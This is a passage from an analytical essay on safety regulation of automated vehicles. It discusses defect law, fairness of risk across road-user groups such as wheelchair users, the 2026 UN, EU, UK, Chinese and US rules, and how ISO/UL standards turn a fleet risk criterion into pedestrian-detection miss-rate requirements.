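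Under NHTSA's guidance, finding a defect may still depend, where appropriate, on how a vehicle's failure rate compares with those of similar vehicles. The guidance cites the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1988), in which the government argued that the rear wheels of General Motors' 1980 X-cars locked too early under braking. The government lost despite having more than 4,000 complaints. A skid is not plainly a failure in the way a broken wheel is, because any car can skid if its driver brakes hard enough for the conditions.

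Missing a pedestrian falls somewhere between a broken wheel and a skid. Every driver occasionally overlooks someone, so a robotaxi company could reasonably ask for a comparison. But the relevant comparison would be of how often that same failure occurs, not of total crash rates. In the wheelchair example, the company's case would be weaker if other systems detected wheelchair users as reliably as human drivers do.

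Waymo's recalls in November 2026 show that a company can claim a good overall safety record and still have to fix a specific fault. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that one recall addressed cars that could enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from this, and it maintains that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The other recall followed a collision involving a car that had obeyed a police officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles.

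Defect law partly supports the argument that a small error rate on one group can rule a system out, because a manufacturer can't excuse a dangerous fault by pointing to lives saved elsewhere. But the law usually applies after cars are on the road, and it normally leads to a repair rather than a ban. It also depends on finding a specific fault. Koopman points out that a car can have the worst crash rate on the market and still avoid a recall if nobody can identify a pattern in its crashes.

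### Every system has a worst group

If analysts divide pedestrians by age, clothing, mobility aid, weather and time of day, some combination will always have the highest error rate. A rule that no group may have an above-average error rate would therefore ban every system and every human driver.

Koopman and Widen's condition avoids this problem because it compares each group's risk from the system with the same group's risk from human drivers. The group at highest risk from a system can still be safer than it was with human drivers. But this works only for fairly broad groups. Analysts who define groups narrowly enough can always find one that is worse off, such as the people whom the automated vehicle hit and a human driver would have avoided.

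Chance can also make a group seem to be in serious danger when a system treats everyone equally well. If analysts divide pedestrians into 100 groups that average 10 misses each, there is about a 76% chance that at least one group will have 18 or more. Smaller groups are even more misleading. If each group averages 0.1 misses, about 10 of the 100 groups will have at least one miss by luck alone, and each of those will seem to have at least ten times the expected risk.

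Koopman limits his condition to a substantive increase in risk for "an identifiable road user demographic", which rules out groups that analysts invent after seeing the crashes. He doesn't explain how to draw up the list of groups, but the objection suggests some rules. Regulators should name the groups before they see the results, and define them by characteristics of people that don't depend on whether they were in a crash. They should also have a reason to include each group, such as that its members are unusually easy to injure, or have a shape, height or way of moving that could cause the software to make errors.

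The threshold for investigating a group should account for how many groups are checked. Suppose regulators name 20 groups that would each average 10 misses at the human rate, and they investigate any group with 21 or more. If the system is as good as human drivers for every group, the chance that they will investigate any group by mistake is about 3%. A system that averages 100 misses for wheelchair users would almost certainly exceed the threshold. When a group is too small for road data to show whether the system is as good as human drivers, developers can stage encounters on a test track.

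A fixed list will still leave out some groups that matter. Few regulators would have thought to list people in bright yellow clothing before engineers found that an early system had trouble detecting them. A group that analysts discover later should count if the problem appears again in new data or if engineers can find its cause. NHTSA's approach to software defects helps here, because a chance cluster of crashes won't have a cause in the code.

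### Human driving is unfair too

Another objection is that human drivers already spread risk unequally, so it is unreasonable to demand fairness from automated cars. In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey discusses large SUVs, which protect their occupants but are more dangerous to people in ordinary cars. Companies sell them mainly to wealthier buyers, and few people think this is wrong.

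The relative test already allows for this, because it starts from today's unequal risks and a system fails only if it raises a group's risk. That makes the test easier to meet, but it also lets automated cars preserve existing unfairness. If human drivers failed to notice wheelchair users ten times as often as other pedestrians, a system that did the same would pass.

According to Koopman and Widen, a 2020 European Commission ethics report went further, recommending that no category of road user should face a higher risk and that automated cars should adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities. Berkey doesn't accept large SUVs as an excuse either. He finds it troubling that wealthy people can buy safety at the expense of people who can't afford the same vehicles.

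Berkey argues that automated cars should spread the risks of the road as equally as possible among everyone who might be harmed, unless there is a morally compelling reason not to. He suggests that pedestrians and cyclists may deserve extra protection because they put others at much less risk than drivers and passengers do. He is mainly concerned with cars that always put their own passengers first in a collision, but the same reasoning applies to a detector that fails on wheelchair users, who would bear more of the danger although they create very little of it.

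### When a veto costs lives

The hardest objection is that refusing permission can lead to more deaths than it prevents. Suppose the developer in the worked example needs a year to fix the wheelchair problem. If regulators make it wait, human drivers will miss 2,000 pedestrians that year, whereas the system would have missed 1,095. Waiting prevents 90 misses of wheelchair users but adds 995 misses of other people, or about 11 for each one it prevents.

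Deployment raises a wheelchair user's chance of being missed by 0.18 percentage points per encounter and lowers every other pedestrian's by 0.01 points. The increase for each wheelchair user is therefore 18 times the decrease for each other pedestrian, given the same number of encounters. Total misses still fall because there are 199 times as many encounters with other pedestrians.

Someone who believes that small benefits to many people can't justify a large burden on a few will side with the wheelchair users. The reply is that the benefits aren't small for everyone. During the year of waiting, some pedestrians will suffer injuries that the system would have prevented. Nobody can identify these pedestrians in advance, but their injuries will be just as bad as a wheelchair user's.

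Berkey thinks that reducing deaths and injuries should take priority when it conflicts with spreading risk equally, even if some people don't benefit. His principle therefore doesn't support a veto in this example if waiting is the only alternative. He expects such conflicts to be rare because people usually don't know which side of a future collision they will be on, so cars that minimise total harm should give everyone roughly equal risk. But wheelchair users know in advance that the system detects their group badly, so this reassurance doesn't apply to them.

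Supporters of a veto can also argue that regulators need not choose between the two groups. If the developer brought the miss rate for wheelchair users down to the human level, the total would fall to 1,005 and no group would be worse off. Refusing permission gives the developer a strong reason to do this work, even though it would barely improve the overall record. Koopman and Widen predict that at least some people concerned with public safety will object to repeated harms that a developer could have prevented at reasonable cost, even if total harm falls.

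If the developer instead promises to fix the problem after deployment, the software update might not work, even though it can reach every car quickly. In late 2025, Waymo updated its software to make its cars stop for school buses with their red lights flashing. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is investigating whether the update failed, and that most of the illegal passes came after Waymo said the fix was in place.

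The harm done by a veto depends mainly on how long the fix takes. In the example, each month of waiting adds about 75 misses to the total, so a one-month delay is a fairly small harm to accept to make sure the cars can detect wheelchair users. If the fix takes five years, the delay adds about 4,500 misses, and a regulator would need a much stronger reason to keep the cars off the road.

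## What regulators require in place of a single number

Proving that total harm has fallen can take years, and a regulator that refuses a car because it puts one group at greater risk has to decide how much extra risk is too much. The newest rules on automated driving set no binding number for either problem. Under most of them, the developer argues in a safety case that the car creates no unreasonable risk, an authority examines the case, and the developer keeps reporting problems once the car is in use.

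### Two UN texts with different legal force

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in which governments agree on vehicle standards, adopted two texts on automated driving. It needed two because governments certify vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation 185 is for countries in a 1958 agreement, which recognise one another's approvals of vehicle types. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) comes under a separate 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

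In early December 2026, neither text directly bound any carmaker. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a global technical regulation formally exists once the World Forum votes for it. Each member of the 1998 agreement should then start adopting all or part of it into national law. A member that decides it can't do so sends the Forum a written explanation.

Regulation 185 is still legally a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the 1958 agreement on 30 July 2026, and the regulation will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It would then enter into force at the end of January 2027, except in countries that had objected or had said they would not apply it yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a starting date about a month after the vote, which is too early for Regulation 185 under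 this procedure.

Both texts cover robotaxis as well as cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. They leave out driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

### What a developer has to show

The general standard requires an ADS to be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that the texts rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the developer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after approval (meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

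A safety management system is the set of procedures a company uses to find and control risks, from the first design until the last car leaves service. If a test driver reports that a car failed to detect a wheelchair user, for example, the procedures should specify who investigates, whether the other test cars keep driving, and who approves the repair. Auditors can check that a company has such procedures and follows them, but this doesn't show them how often the software misses wheelchair users.

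That evidence has to come from testing, and Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, explains that no single method is enough. Developers also have to show that their simulations are credible, which matters a great deal for rare cases. If the software processes a simulated wheelchair differently from a real one, a thousand successful simulated runs are little evidence that the vehicle will respond correctly on the road.

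The safety case ties the evidence to specific claims. A developer might claim that its car detects pedestrians early enough to stop anywhere in its ODD, and support the claim with miss rates from road tests. A reviewer could then ask how many of the pedestrians in those tests used wheelchairs. If only three did, the developer would have to collect more evidence or make a weaker claim.

The texts also contain a rule that applies whatever a system's average collision rate. In the draft GTR, it reads "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions". In May 2026 the engineering body SAE proposed a clarification, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, that would require the developer to find the root cause of every collision in its real-world tests before approval. If the ADS had contributed to a collision, the developer would also have to show how it had dealt with the cause. A single collision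 with a wheelchair user would then require an explanation, but only if it happened during testing.

### Monitoring after approval

Developers must keep monitoring their cars on the road and report safety incidents and system failures. The cars also have to record data that investigators can use after a crash.

The definition of a reportable incident affects how quickly anyone notices a problem with a small group. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the makers of most vehicles sold in the United States, objected that the draft GTR set the reporting threshold too low. It complained that "medical attention" could include getting a bandage from a pharmacy, and that a car might need towing because of minor sensor damage. Such reports take time to process, but a low threshold is useful for rare cases because a minor collision may be the first sign of a fault that will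 later kill someone.

Even a low reporting threshold leaves out most misses. In the earlier wheelchair example, the fleet missed 100 wheelchair users a year and injured two of them. Injury reports would include only those two, and two injuries in a year might look like bad luck.

Regulators therefore want indicators that give a warning before anyone is hurt. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a study of two such measures, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The researchers used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American study of human driving to test how well each measure separated crashes from normal driving. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Distance therefore ranked a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

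These measures are weak when the car's perception fails. If a car never detects a wheelchair user, its records contain no distance to that person, so they would not show a near miss. Finding the near miss would take a second detector, a human reviewer or a complaint from the person who was nearly hit.

### The competent and careful driver

The UN texts don't define the competent and careful driver with a number. Experts have been writing guidance on how developers may use the benchmark. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, under text proposed in July 2026, each developer would explain how it determines and applies the concept, including how it allows for national differences. Developers could use different approaches or combine several, and authorities should not presume that any one is better.

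The text gives examples of two approaches. A developer can compare its car with a model of a reference driver, much as Waymo does with NIEON. The developer can also list what a good driver does, such as slowing down near a crowd of children, and check whether the car does the same. Because NIEON reacts only to visible conflicts, a car could match it and still fail the second check.

The guidance won't add any legal duties. The World Forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A new working group will hold its first meeting in The Hague starting on 7 December 2026, and its agenda includes assessment against the competent and careful driver.

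National authorities have started to specify the details by borrowing from human driving tests. The British government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority RDW, in its work on automated lane keeping, defines a competent and careful driver as someone good enough to begin training as a driving examiner. British agencies have also adapted the framework their driving examiners use.

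A driving test works for people partly because examiners can safely assume many abilities they don't test. A learner who stops for an adult at a crossing will almost certainly recognise a person in a wheelchair, even if none appears during the test, but software may not. An examiner who rides in an automated car for an hour can judge how it handles traffic, but can infer much less about what the software would do in situations that didn't come up.

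### Europe's number and Europe's tests

Since 2022, the European Union has had detailed rules for fully automated vehicles that operate in a set area, on a fixed route or in a car park. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) includes a figure for acceptable risk. It defines unreasonable risk as an "overall level of risk" to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

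This definition is close to positive risk balance. The word "overall" seems to let a gain for one group offset a loss to another, although an authority could cite the reference to comparable "situations" to ask for finer comparisons. Other provisions protect people more directly. In an unavoidable crash, the ADS may not weigh lives by personal characteristics or put occupants' lives ahead of those of people outside the vehicle. Both rules cover deliberate choices in an emergency but don't cover missed detections.

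The manufacturer must define an *acceptance criterion*, the level of risk below which it considers the system acceptable. From this it derives *validation targets*, the amount and kind of test evidence needed to show that the system meets the criterion. It must consider any existing crash data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the technology.

In a footnote the Commission suggests an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on crashes involving buses, coaches, lorries and cars. That is one death in 10 million hours. At an average speed of 50 km/h, the distance is

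10,000,000 hours × 50 km/h = 500,000,000 km,

or one death per 500 million kilometres (about 310 million miles). Because the criterion counts hours, the distance changes with speed. A shuttle that averages 20 km/h could cause a death every 200 million kilometres and still meet it, while a vehicle averaging 100 km/h would have to cover a billion. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it also leads to an absence of unreasonable risk.

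The figure adds all deaths together. If each of the 2,500 cars in the wheelchair example drives 4,000 hours a year, the fleet drives 10 million hours a year, and the criterion allows one death a year. If one in ten of the injuries to wheelchair users were fatal, the fleet would kill 0.2 wheelchair users a year. It could still meet the criterion if it killed no more than 0.8 other people a year on average, even though wheelchair users faced ten times the risk they had faced from human drivers.

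The regulation also sets specific requirements for common traffic conflicts. On urban and rural roads, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in clear view at up to 5 km/h (walking pace), or a cyclist who does so at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian or cyclist from view, the car only has to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. A car travelling at 60 km/h could therefore hit someone at 40 km/h and still comply.

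For road users who move into the car's lane, the Commission sets the limit with a calculation. The car must avoid the collision if the time to collision, when the other road user enters the lane, is longer than

T = v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2

Here v is how much faster the car is travelling than the other road user, β is its maximum braking, ρ is the delay before it starts to brake, and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. The first term has a 2 because a car braking steadily to match the other road user's speed closes half as much distance as it would without braking. With the values for an ordinary car (6 m/s², 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds) and a speed difference of 60 km/h, T is 1.64 seconds, which is a gap of about 27 metres. The rule applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

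A delay of 0.1 seconds before braking is far shorter than a person could manage, so this is a demanding test of braking. It assumes that perception has already recognised the danger. A detector that needed another half second to identify an unusual shape as a person would use almost a third of the available time.

### Rare cases between the number and the tests

The 10⁻⁷ figure covers every situation, but how a vehicle handles any single rare one hardly affects whether it meets the figure. The specific requirements set firm limits only for situations the Commission chose in advance, which leaves out many rare cases.

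| Situation | Specific numerical limit | Broader duty |
|---|---|---|
| An adult walks across in clear view | Avoid the collision at up to 60 km/h | |
| A pedestrian steps out from behind a van | Reduce impact speed by at least 20 km/h | Anticipate hidden pedestrians |
| A student sprints across at 15 km/h | None that guarantees avoidance | Avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions |
| A wheelchair user crosses | No separate limit | Detect and respond appropriately |
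| A worker at road works holds a stop sign | None | Interact safely with road workers |
| Something nobody foresaw | None | Keep overall risk below the chosen criterion |

The sprinting student is an ordinary case that still falls outside the limits. If a pedestrian is moving faster than walking pace and the car can no longer avoid the collision, it may switch to reducing the harm, provided the manufacturer can show that this makes people safer. This is sensible because no car can stop instantly, but it leaves the manufacturer to work out how well the car should cope with people who run, as children often do.

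Wheelchair users are less clearly covered. The Commission names them among the road users that a car might have to detect, but its worked example of listing objects in an ODD includes animals, debris and shopping trolleys and leaves out wheelchairs. An authority may test any performance requirement, so it could put a wheelchair on the track. But a system that randomly missed one wheelchair user in 500 would still have about a 96% chance of passing all of 20 test runs.

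Developers also have to create their own scenarios for "reasonably foreseeable" critical situations, and they shouldn't limit themselves to values already recorded in databases. This fills part of the gap, because a manufacturer would have trouble defending its safety case if it ignored situations as easy to foresee as a running child, a wheelchair or a worker with a sign. The requirement helps less with faults as unexpected as the early system's trouble with yellow clothing.

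### What changed in Europe in 2026

The EU's scheme for small production runs allows no more than 1,500 registrations a year of each type of driverless vehicle that relies on exemptions from the normal rules. This cap also limits the harm from an undiscovered fault. If 1,500 vehicles each drove ten hours a day and only just met the 10⁻⁷ criterion, they would cause about one death every 22 months.

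The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for lifting the cap, but only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. These cars may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in their path, a near-perfect standard that the Commission could set because the speeds are so low.

The tests use the "smallest relevant object", which the Commission defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Testers place it behind a curve, at the top and bottom of ramps and in the middle of a parking space, among other positions. But the manufacturer specifies the object's size, so a manufacturer whose system can't detect a crawling toddler could in principle specify a larger child and pass every test.

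If a manufacturer's test object is too big to represent a toddler, the authority can ask for more scenarios and for tests under additional conditions. It also sets the pass/fail criteria, and the regulation requires the system to avoid all collisions, including those with people smaller than the test object. But the authority has to notice that the object is too big before anyone tests for a toddler.

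### Why Britain rejected a numerical target

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the British government to write a statement of safety principles, which ministers will use to decide whether to authorise a self-driving vehicle. The Act aims for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the country's roads safer than they would otherwise be.

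The government published a draft for consultation on 17 June 2026. During earlier consultations, some people had suggested a target such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance equal to the safest few per cent of them. In *Automated vehicles*, the government gives several reasons for leaving such a target out:

- Showing that a vehicle meets it would take a large amount of evidence, and British trials will be too small to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term.
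- Risk varies between types of road, and some police forces' collision records are unreliable, which makes local comparisons difficult.
- Collision figures become available only after vehicles have been in use, so ministers wouldn't have them when they decide whether to authorise a vehicle.

The last point applies to any target based on crashes, but it doesn't rule out every number. Britain could set a maximum miss rate for children or wheelchair users on a test track, and a developer could measure it before authorisation. This limit would not show how many people a car would injure, but it would protect small groups in a way that an average crash rate doesn't.

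The government also decided against requiring more than careful and competent driving. Industry respondents had argued that nobody could define or measure a higher standard, and the government expected that such a standard would go beyond the UN rules and delay deployment. When an earlier government consulted on the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, and others doubted that automated vehicles could meet this one.

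The draft lists ten principles instead of a number, most of them about behaviour, such as obeying traffic laws and responding to hazards early. The government reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers. This holds only if the vehicles behave the same way in situations that testers haven't observed, which is in doubt for rare cases.

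Under Principle 6, self-driving vehicles should improve road safety "for all", which includes "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This wording would allow a proportionate increase. Elsewhere in the document, the government is stricter, saying that an overall improvement in safety should not come at the expense of any group's safety.

The draft doesn't give a test for what is disproportionate. A tenfold rise in risk for wheelchair users would surely count, but a 10% rise alongside a large fall in total deaths might not. Koopman and Widen would not accept any net transfer of risk onto such a group. The government also says ministers must have "particular regard" to the principles, so the principles guide a decision but don't determine it.

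Principle 6 goes further than the EU's definition of unreasonable risk because it names groups. A developer would need separate evidence about wheelchair users, for example, to show that a vehicle doesn't greatly increase the risk to them. Under Principle 10, comparisons should use unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding human drivers in similar places and circumstances. No final version of the principles appears to have followed by early December 2026.

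### China and the United States

China announced its own rules in August 2026, and they take effect on 1 July 2027. The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that they cover robotaxis and cars with a human backup driver. Manufacturers will have to ensure that their systems are as safe as human drivers and tell buyers about any limitations. Cars that rely on a backup driver must monitor whether that person is ready to take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Chinese representative had told UN negotiators in January that the national rules built on the draft GTR but were more detailed.

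Telling buyers about a car's limitations helps when the buyer is also the person at risk, or can keep the car out of conditions it handles badly. It does little to protect a pedestrian, who cannot know that an approaching car has trouble detecting wheelchairs.

The United States has no federal approval step comparable to Europe's. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which must be objective enough for them to check their own compliance. If a dangerous fault appears later, NHTSA can seek a recall under the law on defects. Some existing standards assume a human driver. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a research project that examined how 81 standards apply to new designs, including vehicles with an ADS.

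NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. It opened a public docket on 31 July 2026 and plans to accept comments for a year. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases, safety management, work zones and deployment without a driver among the possible chapters. So an American developer may receive detailed advice on writing a safety case before any federal rule requires one.

American regulators act mostly after deployment, so they depend heavily on crash reports. In 2026 NHTSA asked to renew its reporting requirements for another three years. According to its summary of the request, the new version would reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information. Rare failures could become harder to spot if this removes reports of minor collisions, which may contain early evidence about a small group, but nothing would be lost if it removes only duplicates.

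### Who decides what is unreasonable?

The strongest criticism of these rules is that they let the manufacturer decide how safe is safe enough. In the EU, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criterion. Under the proposed UN guidance, it chooses how to represent a competent and careful driver. For car parks in Europe, it specifies the smallest person its system must detect in a test.

The choice of risk criteria can determine whether anyone examines rare cases. Suppose one company adopts 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour as its only criterion, and another adds a separate limit on risk to each vulnerable group. Only the second has to collect enough evidence about wheelchair users to show whether it meets that group's limit. An authority could approve both, although the first would have done much less work.

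The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, also complained that the human-driver benchmark in the draft GTR "lacks objective measurement criteria". It said the draft set no clear point at which a developer had done enough testing, so authorities could keep asking for more. A vague threshold could therefore lead to demands that are too strict or too lenient, depending on who applies it.

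But the Alliance also opposed the firmest requirement in the draft, the rule against causing collisions. It argued that no driving system could meet an absolute rule, because sensors can be blocked, people behave unpredictably and cars need time to stop. It asked NHTSA to use a standard based on unreasonable risk instead. The Alliance is right that no developer can promise to cause no collisions, but its proposal would replace a rule that protects each person with one that depends on judging how much risk is tolerable, before anyone has agreed on how to measure that risk.

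Regulators can reply that the manufacturer only proposes a threshold. Under the EU rules, the authority has to check the safety argument through spot checks and tests, and it must be satisfied before it accepts the remaining risk. The manufacturer stays responsible for safety afterwards, and reports from the road can show that its original estimate was wrong. A fixed number would have problems too, since Britain expects it would be years before anyone could show compliance with one. Regulators can also revise the rules. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, calls the UN regulations the start of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology. The new UN working group has until January 2029 to draft amendments.

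How good this reply is depends on whether the authority has engineers who can find the weak point in an argument that the company has spent years preparing. The Alliance doubts that outside testers have the technical capacity. Reviewing these arguments is also getting harder. Japan warned in October 2026 that when one AI model does the whole driving task, it is difficult to see how the car reached a decision or to find the cause of a crash. A reviewer of such a system may also be unable to check perception separately.

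The UN texts also have gaps. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom pointed out in September 2026 that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no specific provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions match no requirement. Later amendments can fix this, but they would not by themselves make an authority ask for results on a particular group. Under the EU rules, an authority that wanted evidence about wheelchair users could run tests to get it, but neither the 10⁻⁷ criterion nor the pedestrian limits require it to.

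## How engineering standards turn a risk limit into a requirement on perception

An engineer can't test a pedestrian detector for "unreasonable risk", so the detector needs a measurable requirement, such as a limit on the share of pedestrians it may miss. The engineer also needs a reason to think that a car whose detector meets this requirement is safe enough. Five technical standards describe how to derive such a requirement from a limit on risk, but they leave the developer to work out the number.

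### What the five standards cover

| Standard | Subject | Example of a problem it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults | A camera freezes and keeps sending the same picture |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a fault | A working camera and detector miss a wheelchair user at dusk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Artificial intelligence in vehicles | The training images contain too few wheelchairs |
| ISO/TS 5083 | The whole ADS | Nobody has decided how much of the total risk may come from missed pedestrians |
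| UL 4600 | The safety case | The argument for release never mentions wheelchair users |

ISO 26262 is the oldest of the five. Engineers who follow it list how a part could malfunction and rate each resulting hazard for severity, exposure and *controllability*, which is how easily a driver or someone else could still prevent the harm. The three ratings give a grade from A to D, with D requiring the strictest design and testing. A fault gets a D if it could kill someone in a situation that arises on almost every drive and hardly anyone could prevent the crash. If the situation arises less than once a year for most drivers, the same fault gets only an A, so rarity already lowers the requirements at this stage. Koopman and Widen add that controllability is hard to rate when the car has no driver.

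The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current. A third-edition draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, reached the voting stage in October 2026. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the third edition would not appear before 2027.

A detector may miss a wheelchair user even though it has no fault and works as built. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. The weakness can lie in the specification, if it doesn't require the car to detect wheelchairs, or in the technology, if the detector can't recognise one in poor light. A circumstance that exposes the weakness, such as dusk, is called a *triggering condition*.

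The standard divides driving situations into four classes, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. An adult crossing in daylight is a known, safe situation. A wheelchair user crossing at dusk is a known, hazardous situation once testers have seen the detector fail. Bright yellow clothing created an unknown, hazardous situation for the early system that had trouble with it, until engineers noticed. The fourth class consists of unknown situations that the car would handle safely.

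Developers try to shrink both hazardous classes. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes this work as a loop. Testers first check the known hazardous situations, and engineers change the system if the remaining risk is too high. Testers then search for unknown hazards and add any they find to the list of known ones. Finally, the developer estimates how likely the car is to meet a hazard that nobody has found, and either accepts that risk or repeats the loop.

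ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies these ideas to machine learning. It covers dangerous behaviour caused by an AI component's inadequate outputs as well as by errors in its design or hardware. It also addresses the quality and completeness of data, which neither of the older standards was written to cover in detail.

ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers the complete ADS. It has chapters on choosing risk acceptance criteria and deriving safety requirements, and an annex on AI. It exempts any ADS that was operating or in development before it was published in April 2025, which probably includes most of the robotaxis now on the road. In December 2025, ISO marked it for revision.

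UL 4600, from the American standards body UL, covers the argument that ties all this evidence together. It gives developers long lists of topics to consider and counts property damage and injury to animals as losses, along with harm to people. It also strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards. ISO 26262 doesn't require this, and Koopman and Widen explain that in practice carmakers treat a vehicle as safe once no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. Under that approach, a vehicle could be treated as safe even if many small risks added up to a large one.

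### From deaths per hour to misses per encounter

The process starts with an acceptance criterion for the whole vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) derives one from crash statistics in an example about a system that drives in traffic jams. The example uses illustrative figures of 10 deaths, 140 severe injuries and 750 slight injuries per billion hours of human driving. To have a positive risk balance, the system would have to cause less than one death per 100 million hours. If it also had to cause fewer injuries than human drivers, it could cause no more than one injury of any severity per about 1.1 million hours.

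Engineers can estimate a vehicle's risk with the earlier sum (exposure × failure rate × severity), taken over every scenario in the ODD, as *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) explains. To set a requirement, they do the calculation in reverse. They start with the permitted harm and divide until only the miss rate is left:

m = (A × s) / (e × h)

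Here m is the permitted miss rate per encounter, A is the acceptance criterion in deaths per hour, s is the share of A given to one hazard, e is the number of encounters per hour, and h is the chance that a miss leads to a death.

In the invented fleet from the earlier wheelchair example, 2,500 cars drive a total of 10 million hours a year and encounter 10 million pedestrians, an average of one per hour of driving.

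1. The developer adopts the European Commission's indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. For this fleet, that is one death a year.
2. It gives 10% of this to the hazard "perception misses a pedestrian", which leaves the rest for brake faults, bad predictions and everything else. The hazard may now cause 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour.
3. With one encounter per hour, that is also 10⁻⁸ deaths per encounter.
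4. One miss in 50 injures someone and one injury in ten is fatal, so one miss in 500 kills. The permitted miss rate is 10⁻⁸ × 500 = 5 × 10⁻⁶, or one pedestrian in 200,000.

The whole fleet may therefore miss at most 50 pedestrians a year. The system in the earlier example missed 1,095, about 22 times that limit, so it would fail even though it missed far fewer people than the human drivers it replaced.

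Dividing the criterion this way also makes testing more manageable. With a car that only just meets the criterion, testers would wait an average of 10 million hours to see a death, but only about 200,000 hours to see a missed pedestrian. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) includes this kind of division in its review of ways to reduce the test evidence a developer needs.

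The saving depends on the other numbers being right. The 10% share is a choice, and someone has to check that the shares for all hazards total no more than 100%. If the estimated chance that a miss is fatal were one in 50 instead of one in 500, the permitted miss rate would be ten times lower.

That chance also varies from one miss to the next, since overlooking someone on a distant pavement is less serious than overlooking someone in the car's path. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) accounts for this by predicting where the car and the missed object will go while the car brakes. If they would come too close, the method estimates the speed of impact and factors in whether the other road user has a crumple zone. A miss that would probably kill someone reduces the perception score to zero, and one with almost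 no effect reduces it by a tenth. The researchers chose these weights themselves, so a developer would need injury data to turn them into the h in the formula.

The limit per encounter must then be converted into a limit per image, because detectors work on individual images. Suppose the car has five images in which to detect someone before it is too late to brake, and one detection is enough. If misses are independent, the detector can miss the person in almost 9% of images and still meet the limit of one in 200,000 encounters. If it tends to miss the same people in every image, its miss rate may have to be thousands of times lower.

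### What the calculation does to a rare group

Now suppose the developer lists "perception misses a wheelchair user" as a separate hazard and gives it the same 10% share. Because the formula divides by exposure, it allows a higher miss rate for rarer groups, even though listing the hazard separately looks like special protection.

| | All pedestrians | Wheelchair users | Wheelchair users, if rarer |
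|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters per year | 10,000,000 | 50,000 | 500 |
| Permitted deaths per year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Permitted misses per year | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Permitted miss rate | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |

Human drivers in this example miss one wheelchair user in 5,000. A system could therefore meet its requirement while missing wheelchair users five times as often as people do, or 500 times as often if wheelchair users were rarer. Counting them with all other pedestrians protects them no better, because all 50 permitted misses could involve wheelchair users.

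The calculation isn't wrong, since it does what a limit on total deaths requires. Protecting each member of the group takes a limit on the risk per encounter. If r is the highest acceptable chance of death in one encounter, the formula becomes

m = r / h

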